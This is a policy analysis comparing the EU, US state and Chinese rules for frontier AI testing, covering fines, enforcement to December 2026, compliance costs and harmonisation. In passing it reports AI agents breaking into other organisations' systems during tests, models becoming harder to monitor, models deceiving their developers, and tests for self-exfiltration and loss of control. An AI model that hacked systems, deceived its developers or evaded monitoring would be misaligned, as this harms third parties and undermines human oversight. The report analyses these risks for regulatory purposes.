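A earns $600 million in about 11 days and $1 million in about 26 minutes. B's maximum fine in the EU is the fixed sum, because 3 percent of its revenue is only $9 million. The fixed sum is the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and it is more than 5 percent of B's revenue. Smaller developers can therefore be fined a larger share of their revenue, though the Commission must keep every fine proportionate.

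### The enforcement record to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, monitor use after release and handle outside safety recommendations, and how much access they give outside evaluators. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, which are unrelated to dangerous-capability testing.

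In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into the two American companies over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

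The Commission sent the two companies more questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

California has gone further against OpenAI. In late September, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden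 State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

The claims include public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). This general legal claim existed long before SB 53 and doesn't depend on it, which matters because state officials had said that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to stop the harmful conduct and pay to repair the damage, so a developer may risk far more in California than SB 53's $1 million limit. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

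Chinese officials have acted against far more products. In June 2025, the CAC reported that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents. The targets included services that had skipped filing, which also allows a provider to avoid the official content tests.

| Date | Authority | Step | Connection with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
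| June 2025 | CAC | Reports action against more than 3,500 AI products | Some had skipped filing, which includes content tests |
| August 24, 2026 | AI Office | First formal requests | Partly, including outside evaluators' access |
| August 2026 | AI Office | Copyright questions to more than 30 companies | None |
| Late September 2026 | California attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI | Concerns a breach during a test |
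| October 2026 | European Commission | Confirms requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies | Includes how the two American labs contain and test models |
| November 2026 | European Commission | More questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Concerns incidents during tests and the response to them |
| November 16, 2026 | California attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Alleges unsafe development and testing |

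Most of the American and European enforcement steps concern harm during tests rather than a failure to test. No authority has publicly accused a developer of using too few participants, setting a threshold too high or leaving out a required risk. The questions about outside evaluators come closest to addressing the quality of testing.

The EU may also struggle to punish the incidents themselves. Lawyers told Euronews that the AI Act doesn't cover testing because of its research exemption, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts. But the exemption wouldn't necessarily protect a developer that gave the Commission false answers, since that is a separate ground for a fine.

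### Whether the penalties deter

The state fines are too small to change a large developer's decision by themselves. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost A about $330 million in sales. If A could avoid that delay by skipping a promised test, a $1 million fine would take away only 0.3 percent of the gain, even if A were certain to pay it. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would make skipping the test unprofitable only if A thought it had at least a 55 percent chance of paying the full amount. A fine of half the maximum would be less than the gain even if A were certain to pay it.

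The chance of a fine depends partly on how many staff look for violations. In July, Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe gave almost the same numbers, with 40 of 140 staff working on AI safety, so the office seems to have grown little in preparation.

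Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a policy organisation that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This is sensible, because 34 people could examine five companies closely but not 50. The AI Office can also get help from outsiders through a secure channel it has opened for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. Developer C, the European firm that fine-tunes B's model, could use the second channel if it suspected that B had hidden a bad result.

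More staff would help regulators less if those staff had to rely on developers' own reports of test results. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. In the American states, raising fines without setting minimum standards for safety frameworks could encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, since breaking a precise commitment would cost them more.

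The usual reply is that developers care more about their market and reputation than about fines. For the EU, the numbers support this. If a fifth of A's revenue came from the EU and all of it depended on the withdrawn model, A would lose about $330 million for each month off the market, and two months of losses would exceed the largest possible fine. A could reduce the loss by moving customers to an older model, but it might permanently lose some of them to competitors. Anthropic agreed to new conditions after the June export controls, which suggests that losing access to a market can change a company's behavior within weeks.

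The Commission's power to recall models deters developers only if they believe it would be used. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But withdrawing a popular model would disrupt the European companies that rely on it, and the US government would probably object. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

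The risk of reputational damage can deter developers even without a fine, but only if customers and investors learn what went wrong. Christoph argues that large online platforms changed their behaviour once the Commission opened public proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act, though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He doesn't measure that effect, and the AI Office's requests are less visible than formal proceedings. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may do more reputational damage than those requests, because the state has made its accusations in public and the company will have to answer them in court.

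## The cost of overlapping regimes and how to run one testing programme for all of them

The most detailed published estimate puts the direct cost of testing and documenting a frontier model at around one million euros, a very small share of what the model costs to build. Delaying a launch can cost far more, since a large developer may lose several million dollars a day. A developer can run most of the EU tests once and write separate reports for the EU and the three American states, but China's content tests need separate work.

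### What the published estimates measure

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates how much the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models would have added to developers' costs. The non-profit assumed that internal testing of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would require five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. It added a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. It based the cost of outside tests on expert interviews and comparable industries, and the cost of documentation on the Commission's impact assessment for high-risk AI systems.

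| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the EU was then negotiating, and low costs helped its argument. It made some cautious assumptions, for example that a model would fail its first outside evaluation and need another. But its figure for internal tests covers only salaries and leaves out computing time, laboratory space and payments to trial participants.

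The final rules also differ from the draft. The earlier estimate for testing one model on the Code of Practice's four named risks was 400 working days. At the highest salary in the analysis, that would cost about €770,000, nearly twice the figure for outside tests on the largest model. Even ten times the estimated total would be under 1 percent of the investment in a model of that size.

The nearest equivalent for the state laws is an estimate in hours. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading chatbots to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate a frontier developer's workload. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The highest first-year estimate comes to roughly $280,000 at about $101 an hour, the lawyers' wage in an official Californian assessment of privacy rules. Chatbot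 guesses are weak evidence, and Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the bill. The version the chatbots read also required audits, which New York has since dropped.

Official estimates are not much firmer. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews a proposed federal rule that would have required quarterly reports to the Commerce Department from companies with the largest models or computing clusters. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. With only five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the total was much too low, though they had an interest in a high figure.

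The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what SB 53 would cost the state. The Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year, mostly for eight staff. The analysis does not estimate developers' costs, and it covers the July 2025 text of the bill, which included audits.

KPMG notes that Illinois will charge each large developer a pro rata share of its administrative costs. If Illinois also spent $2 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000, more than the highest first-year estimate for RAISE. The yearly audit will cost extra, and it has no market price yet because it doesn't start until 2028.

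### What industry critics say about the burden

Much of the industry's criticism is about audits and differences between states. The technology trade group CCIA argues that compulsory audits would create inflexible costs without making models safer. It says the EU's Code, by contrast, lets developers choose internal assessments, but the Code allows this only in two exceptional cases.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours a federal moratorium on new state AI rules, warned that under one state bill, a shortage of auditors and long waits could slow even rich developers. The same could happen in Illinois, where several large developers will need their first audits at about the same time.

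Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh their local benefits. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Anthropic has proposed applying transparency rules only to the largest developers, which would exempt most start-ups but not Anthropic itself.

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that the EU's rules fall mainly on American companies. Of the 12 developers that have probably passed the EU's compute threshold, seven are American and one is European. Nagrath, who writes for a Washington think tank that wants simpler EU rules, concentrates on fines and doesn't estimate compliance costs. The 7 percent ceiling on fines that the article cites applies to other parts of the AI Act, and the ceiling for general-purpose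 models is 3 percent.

The objection to basing fines on total turnover is still reasonable at the lower rate. Three percent of Microsoft's 2025 revenue of $281.7 billion is about $8.5 billion, or 65 percent of the $13 billion a year that its AI business was earning. The article's claim that Chinese companies face no comparable burden is less convincing, because a Chinese lab with a model above the threshold has the same testing duties if it offers the model in Europe.

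### Delay and the size of the developer

Some widely quoted cost figures are not for frontier testing. Fortune (2026) describes PerceptIn, a small company that closed after compliance costs exceeded $344,000 per deployment project, but the article's examples of conflicting rules concern hiring tools, not dangerous capabilities. The newsletter article *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* cites a German official estimate that compliance for a high-risk AI system costs about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. Developer C, the European firm that fine-tunes another company's model, might face costs like these if it sold a hiring tool.

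Among developers with testing duties, the direct costs weigh more heavily on smaller ones. Developer B, the Chinese lab with $300 million in revenue, has a model about the size of GPT-4, for which The Future Society's total is €1.03 million. Developer A, the large American company, has $20 billion in revenue and a model somewhat above the largest size in the table. On these figures, testing and documents cost B nearly 50 times as much as they cost A relative to revenue, partly because the €360,000 for documents is a flat amount.

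In the earlier example of a launch that raises A's revenue by a tenth, each day of delay costs A about $5.5 million in sales. Even if A's direct costs were ten times The Future Society's estimate, they would equal only about three days of delay. A can therefore save more by booking evaluators early and leaving time for repeat tests than by cutting the testing budget.

Waiting is probably B's largest cost in China too. For a text-only service, people would have to judge 5,600 answers and training items to cover the filing standard's samples, if they also judge the refusal tests. At two minutes each, that takes about 190 hours. At five minutes each, writing the minimum of 3,000 test questions would take another 250 hours, bringing the total to less than three months of one person's time. If the new chatbot would raise B's revenue by a tenth, a nine-week delay in the filing would cost about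 $5 million in sales.

### Which results a developer can reuse

A sensible starting point is *SCITUS* (2026), a method for Canadian organisations that face several sets of AI rules. The organisation extracts each requirement from the legal texts, notes when it applies and to whom, and groups overlapping requirements. It then designs one procedure that satisfies every version and adds any local details.

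METR's side-by-side reference covers much of this for the EU and US states. Anthropic's compliance plan for SB 53 covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to the summary in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Much of the testing behind that plan should therefore also be useful in the EU.

| Work | EU | Three states | China |
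|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests | Full results in the Model Report | Same results, new summary | Not required |
| Cyberattack tests | Full results, with and without a human attacker | Same results for a model acting alone, new summary | Not required |
| Loss-of-control tests | Full results | Same results, new summary, also useful for reports on internal use | Not required |
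| Theft, extortion or violence by a model acting alone | May overlap with loss-of-control tests | Probably extra test scenarios | Not required |
| Attacks on safeguards | Full results | Same results, new summary | Little use, because the standard tests ordinary refusals |
| Manipulation tests | Separate test | Not required | Not required |
| Other systemic risks the developer identifies | Separate tests where needed | Not required | Limited overlap, for example on discrimination |
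| Content, refusal and training-data tests | Not required | Not required | Separate tests |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Attach if available | Describe how far evaluators took part | No use for the content assessment |

A should design each shared test to the Code's standard and include the details the states need, so that it can reuse the results. For example, its biology trial needs the comparison group with web search, and its cyber tests should record separately what the model does alone and what it does under human direction. If each risk takes 100 working days to test, repeating the tests of the three shared risks for the states would take another 300 days and produce almost no new information.

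The government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, run their own evaluations, so A's results can help them plan but can't replace their work. A also can't run the federal review's classified benchmark in advance.

The developer can combine some supporting work too. The Code requires a security goal that covers at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The US state laws require the developer to describe how it protects its model weights, so one security plan can support both. One yearly written notice about whistleblower rights can also cover California, Illinois and the Code if it lists the reporting channels for each.

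Companies' existing safety frameworks are a starting point. According to CSIS, a 2025 study from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several of these frameworks with the Code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares such frameworks with international risk-management standards and finds both agreement and gaps. This second comparison is useful for the frameworks required by US state law, which must explain how the developer incorporates international standards.

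A framework can cover the right topics without making detailed enough commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a developer that assumes its old framework already meets the Code may find that it covers the required topics in too little detail.

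### Meeting the strictest rule everywhere or tailoring by market

For tests of dangerous capabilities, A should usually follow the strictest rule everywhere, because its model is the same in each market and the Code is stricter than the state laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three state laws as one coherent regime that brings American regulation closer to the EU's. *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, also finds overlaps between California's rules and the EU's, but warns that companies need to plan for the differences.

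Record-keeping is easy to standardise. According to CSIS, developers generally have to keep compliance documents for the model's lifetime plus five years, while the EU requires ten years. A developer can keep everything for whichever period is longer. Storage costs little, and staff don't have to work out which rule applies to each file.

Leaving out a test that only one market requires saves relatively little. If five people each spent 20 business days on the manipulation test, skipping it would save about €190,000 at the salary used earlier. But if A ran it after all the other tests and held the worldwide launch until it was finished, the four-week delay would cost about $150 million. A should run the manipulation test alongside the others. If that isn't possible, A could launch in the United States first and in the EU when the test is complete.

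Applying the strictest rule everywhere makes no sense for political content. If A applied the Chinese refusal requirements worldwide, its chatbot would refuse lawful questions that European and American users expect it to answer. A should keep its Chinese version and that version's test results separate from the others.

A also needs to tailor its public promises, because California can enforce them. A can run every test to the Code's standard without copying all of the Code into its Californian framework. For example, it could use that framework to promise a biology trial with a comparison group, and mention the manipulation tests only in its EU documents. This limits A's legal risk, but Californians learn less about what A tests.

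B's model is currently too small for the state laws, so B needs only the EU and Chinese programmes. If it expects its next model to pass 10^26 FLOP, it should still record its EU tests in a form it can later summarise for the states.

### Where combined programmes go wrong

A common failure is to promise different things to different regulators. Suppose A's Californian framework requires its biology filter to withstand a month of attacks before release, while its EU framework requires only two weeks. Releasing the model after three weeks would meet the EU commitment but break the Californian one. The AI Office might also ask why A's public Californian framework treats a month as necessary. A can prevent this by keeping one master framework, with annexes for local requirements, and having one person approve every change.

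Ambiguous promises cause trouble even when a company has only one framework. The blog Controlplane Labs describes a February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had classified as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that were also capable of long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous. The blog agrees with the critics, but whichever side is right, OpenAI had to defend its interpretation after the release.

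A developer can look for such problems by giving two employees the draft framework and an older model's test results. If they disagree about whether the company could have released that model, the wording needs work. Clear wording may become more important in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how the state implements SB 53. Two of their colleagues on the report have since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic.

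Results also become outdated when the model changes. Suppose A's model completes a hacking task in 20 percent of attempts at launch and 35 percent after an update gives it better tools. Its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts rises from 67 to 88 percent. Every document that relies on the old result, including the Model Report and the state summary, is then out of date. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) summarises SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose and justify substantial modifications, but A first has to notice that an update was substantial.

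A short automated test after each update would help A decide when to retest in full. If the true success rate is 20 percent, a test of 200 attempts would give a result above 26 percent only about 2 percent of the time, so A could treat anything higher as a reason for a full retest. This threshold would almost certainly catch a rise in the true rate to 35 percent, but it would usually miss a rise to 23 percent. Because several small rises could add up to a large one, A should compare each result with the one from the last full assessment, not the one from the previous update. It should also record the exact model version, tools and safeguards with each result.

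Developers can make simpler mistakes by relying on summaries of the laws. CSIS gives 15 days as the usual deadline for incident reports in Illinois, while the enacted law gives 72 hours. A company that used the longer deadline could report 12 days late. Developers could also miss a renewal. METR notes that large developers must renew their Illinois disclosure statement every year, and that operating without a current one can cost $1,000 a day.

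## Attempts to make the regimes compatible

Governments have tried to reduce the overlap by copying each other's laws, accepting each other's reports, overriding local rules and holding international talks. Copying has helped most. New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions, so a developer can use the same tests in all three states. But as of early December 2026, none of these attempts appears to have exempted a developer from a test or report that was already required.

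### Copying between the states

New York's original bill was much less like California's law than the current version is. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 selected developers by their spending on computing, not by revenue, and also covered small models distilled from a frontier model. The original fines, reported by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, were ten times the current ones.

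| | New York bill, June 2025 | New York, as amended | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule |
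| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk of such harm | Banned | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |

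The incident deadline is the remaining difference most likely to catch a developer unprepared. The states also differ on whistleblowing and audits. New York has no whistleblower protections, while Illinois requires large developers to give anonymous internal reporters monthly updates and is the only state of the three to require an audit. New York's new AI office will charge developers fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, so a large developer will pay for supervision in both New York and Illinois. California and Illinois prevent their cities from adding their own rules, but New York's law does not address this, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

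Copying between the state laws prevented duplicate testing. New York's June 2025 bill would have required Developer A, the large American company, to assess its model against a second definition of disaster and decide whether the state allowed the release. Now one set of assessments serves all three states, but A must still file separately in each. Once all three laws fully apply, A's usual quarterly summaries of internal-use risks will require 12 submissions a year, although A should need to write only four different texts.

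More states may adopt the same template. According to CSIS, a Massachusetts bill follows it, while a Michigan bill selects models by computing cost and lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS suggests that California's final text had a "lock-in effect" on later bills and that Michigan may eventually follow. However, the text being copied is the less demanding one, so copying has reduced developers' costs partly by removing requirements, including New York's ban on dangerous releases.

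### Clauses that accept a federal report

Under a clause reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own incident reporting. The federal rule must set reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. To use this alternative, a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule then also violates the state act.

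New York copied the clause, and the New York State Senate text specifies that the federal rule doesn't have to require reports to New York, so one report to the federal government could replace the state filing. The federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

California's clause compares federal and state rules only on incident reporting, so developers would still need a safety framework and a transparency report if a federal standard were designated. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the clause more broadly, as a safe harbour for developers that meet a federal standard similar to SB 53's. Illinois has its own version, which also requires the federal standard to mandate outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

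The clauses have probably not spared any developer a report so far. The New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force, and California has little to designate because no general federal law requires developers to report dangerous incidents. The voluntary incident practices that three federal agencies published in late 2026 might count as guidance documents, but California could designate them only if it found their reporting standards as strict as its own.

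A future federal rule might still not satisfy every state. A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would match California's but would be five times as long as New York's, so New York could hardly call it equivalent. The states' equivalence clauses also exclude foreign rules. A developer that reports an incident to the EU's AI Office must still report it to California, even though the EU's Code of Practice requires more detail.

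### The executive order and the litigation task force

On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* dates the task force's creation to January 2026. The order also outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

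The order can't cancel a state law by itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* sets out the necessary steps: the Commerce Department refers a law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court blocks the law. Until then, developers have to comply.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado's law covers algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the government argues that it violates the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination. That argument would be little use against the three frontier laws, which contain no rules on discrimination.

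The government does not appear to have sued over any of those three laws, so the task force has not freed frontier developers from any required test or report. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding also did not stop Illinois from enacting its law about seven months after the order.

### Bills to override state law

Congress could directly override existing and future state AI laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026. An earlier attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

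On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not general laws or rules on how companies offer and use AI after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that the draft would have affected the three frontier laws most, and warns that the line between development and deployment is hard to draw. For example, a transparency report due on release day describes tests done during development.

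The draft kept much of the state template, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the requirement to publish a safety framework. Developers would have had to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days. The definition of an incident no longer required actual harm, but it did not cover models that deceive their developers.

Under this draft, A would have filed fewer reports but faced more audits. The first audit would have been due within a year of enactment and another every six months after that, making five in the first three years, compared with three under a yearly rule like Illinois's. The federal auditors would also have judged whether A's safeguards were adequate, while Illinois auditors mainly check whether A followed its own framework.

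Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the override during seven weeks of consultation, and incident reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Public Knowledge, a public-interest group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill.

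Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

### One national rule or state experiments

The usual argument for having federal law override state AI laws is that differing state rules are costly. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law will help consumers and industry only if it is a single statute that replaces state rules. Otherwise, he expects the same confusion and expense that differing state rules have caused for other digital technologies.

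CSIS prefers to let states experiment and have Congress learn from the results. After California's strict bill failed, its lighter successor became a model for other states and for the Great American AI Act draft. On this view, Congress can write a better law because states have already found out which provisions can pass.

The three frontier laws are similar, which weakens both arguments. A patchwork of laws is expensive when the laws conflict, and these mostly require the same tests and documents. A federal override would spare A some duplicate filings but very little testing. The patchwork argument is stronger for state AI laws as a whole, because legislators have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects.

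The three state laws are so similar that comparing them would reveal little. The main difference is Illinois's audit, which won't start until 2028. If Congress overrode the state laws before then, nobody would learn whether that audit finds problems that developers miss. A federal audit would provide some of the same evidence, but without states to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise the forms and deadlines nationally while letting states add checks such as audits. This would remove most of developers' duplicate paperwork, though they would still face different audit rules.

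### Agreement on how to govern, but not on what

CSIS found that the EU and US states largely agree on the tools, such as safety frameworks, but not on which models, risks and incidents those tools should cover.

CSIS doubts that the EU simply exported its approach. It notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came first and supplied the compute threshold that most state bills use. It attributes the resemblance mainly to the people involved. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, and then chaired a working group for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the expert report that preceded SB 53. Many of the same civil society groups, some with the same funders, contributed on both sides of the Atlantic, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind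 and Meta.

These links help explain why the texts share so many ideas, but they don't prove that the experts caused the similarity. Companies had already published safety frameworks, and legislators in both places may have copied from those. Agreement within a small group is also weak evidence that the shared approach works, because its members may overlook the same problems.

The resemblance lets a company reuse its own results, but it hasn't led to mutual recognition. Companies can't use a Californian transparency report in place of the AI Office's Model Report, or vice versa.

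### Joint government tests and the G7 questionnaire

Government testers have cooperated more closely than regulators. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release. That November, nine countries and the EU founded an international network of such institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, members tested an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. This is a practical obstacle to mutual recognition, because a regulator can't rely on a foreign score if its own testers would have got a different one.

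A joint test may spare a developer from hosting two government teams one after the other. However, both the British and the American tests were voluntary, and developers still had to do their own testing, so the network has not removed any legally required test. Secrecy may also make cooperation harder, because other governments can't reuse results they haven't seen. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out that month's executive order.

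The G7, a group of rich democracies, uses a common questionnaire to show how companies follow its voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched the questionnaire in February 2025. Companies describe how they identify risks, test for them and protect their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, and companies can reuse parts of their safety frameworks to complete it. But it covers a company's general practices, while a Model Report contains the results for one model. None of the EU, US state or Chinese rules accepts the questionnaire in place of a required document, so companies that take part complete it in addition to any reports those rules require.

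### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits in September 2026, during President Xi's visit to Washington. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two governments planned another exchange by November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

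The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

The incident channel connects governments, so it doesn't replace a developer's reports. If an agent built by Developer B, the Chinese lab, attacked an American hospital, officials could use the channel to explain that the Chinese state hadn't ordered the attack. B would still have to file any report required by Chinese or EU law. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which matters more than reducing paperwork, but it has not removed any duplicate tests or reports.

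The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks didn't continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on their reliance on diplomats and generalist officials who had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over them.

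According to Asia Society, neither the United States nor China has a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. In the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but can't decide whether companies may release them, while security agencies have authority but less testing experience. Even if the two presidents agreed on a common test, it isn't clear which agencies would run it and act on the result.

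Weapons risks may be the easiest place to start. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, and China's governance framework recognises the risk of AI being misused for such weapons. Neither government wants terrorists to acquire them. Cooperation on hacking would be harder, because each side would worry about revealing its own methods. In November, Wang Ruomeng, the Chinese planning official who had promised new safety standards, called on countries to coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities, iFeng reports. This could be a useful start if it covered flaws in widely used software rather than secret tools.

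### Why Europe and the United States are easier to align

The EU and the American states already ask developers for much of the same evidence, and both let them decide whether to release a model. They could therefore reduce duplication without settling any deep disagreement. A shared form for incident reports would be a good start.

California could also extend its recognition clause to reports made under the EU's Code. The Code's longest deadline for a first report is 15 days, the same as California's usual deadline, so the EU deadlines would rarely be too long for California. California would still need a separate report when a model deceived its developer without causing any of the harms on the EU's list. Recognition would be harder in New York, because several of the Code's deadlines are longer than New York's 72 hours.

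The main obstacle is political. The EU's AI Office has no US federal counterpart administering a similar testing law, and the White House has spent a year trying to displace the state laws that most resemble the EU's. State officials could still agree on common forms with the AI Office, but a federal override might soon make their work irrelevant.

A shared form can't make China's regime compatible with the others, because the governments disagree about what counts as harm. Chinese officials also decide whether a public chatbot may launch, so they would give up some control over political speech if they accepted foreign test results.

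There is also less duplication to remove, because B doesn't currently have to repeat its EU tests of dangerous capabilities for Chinese officials. If China adopted such tests, B would at first have more work. Whether it could then use one set of results in both places would depend on the EU and China having common methods.
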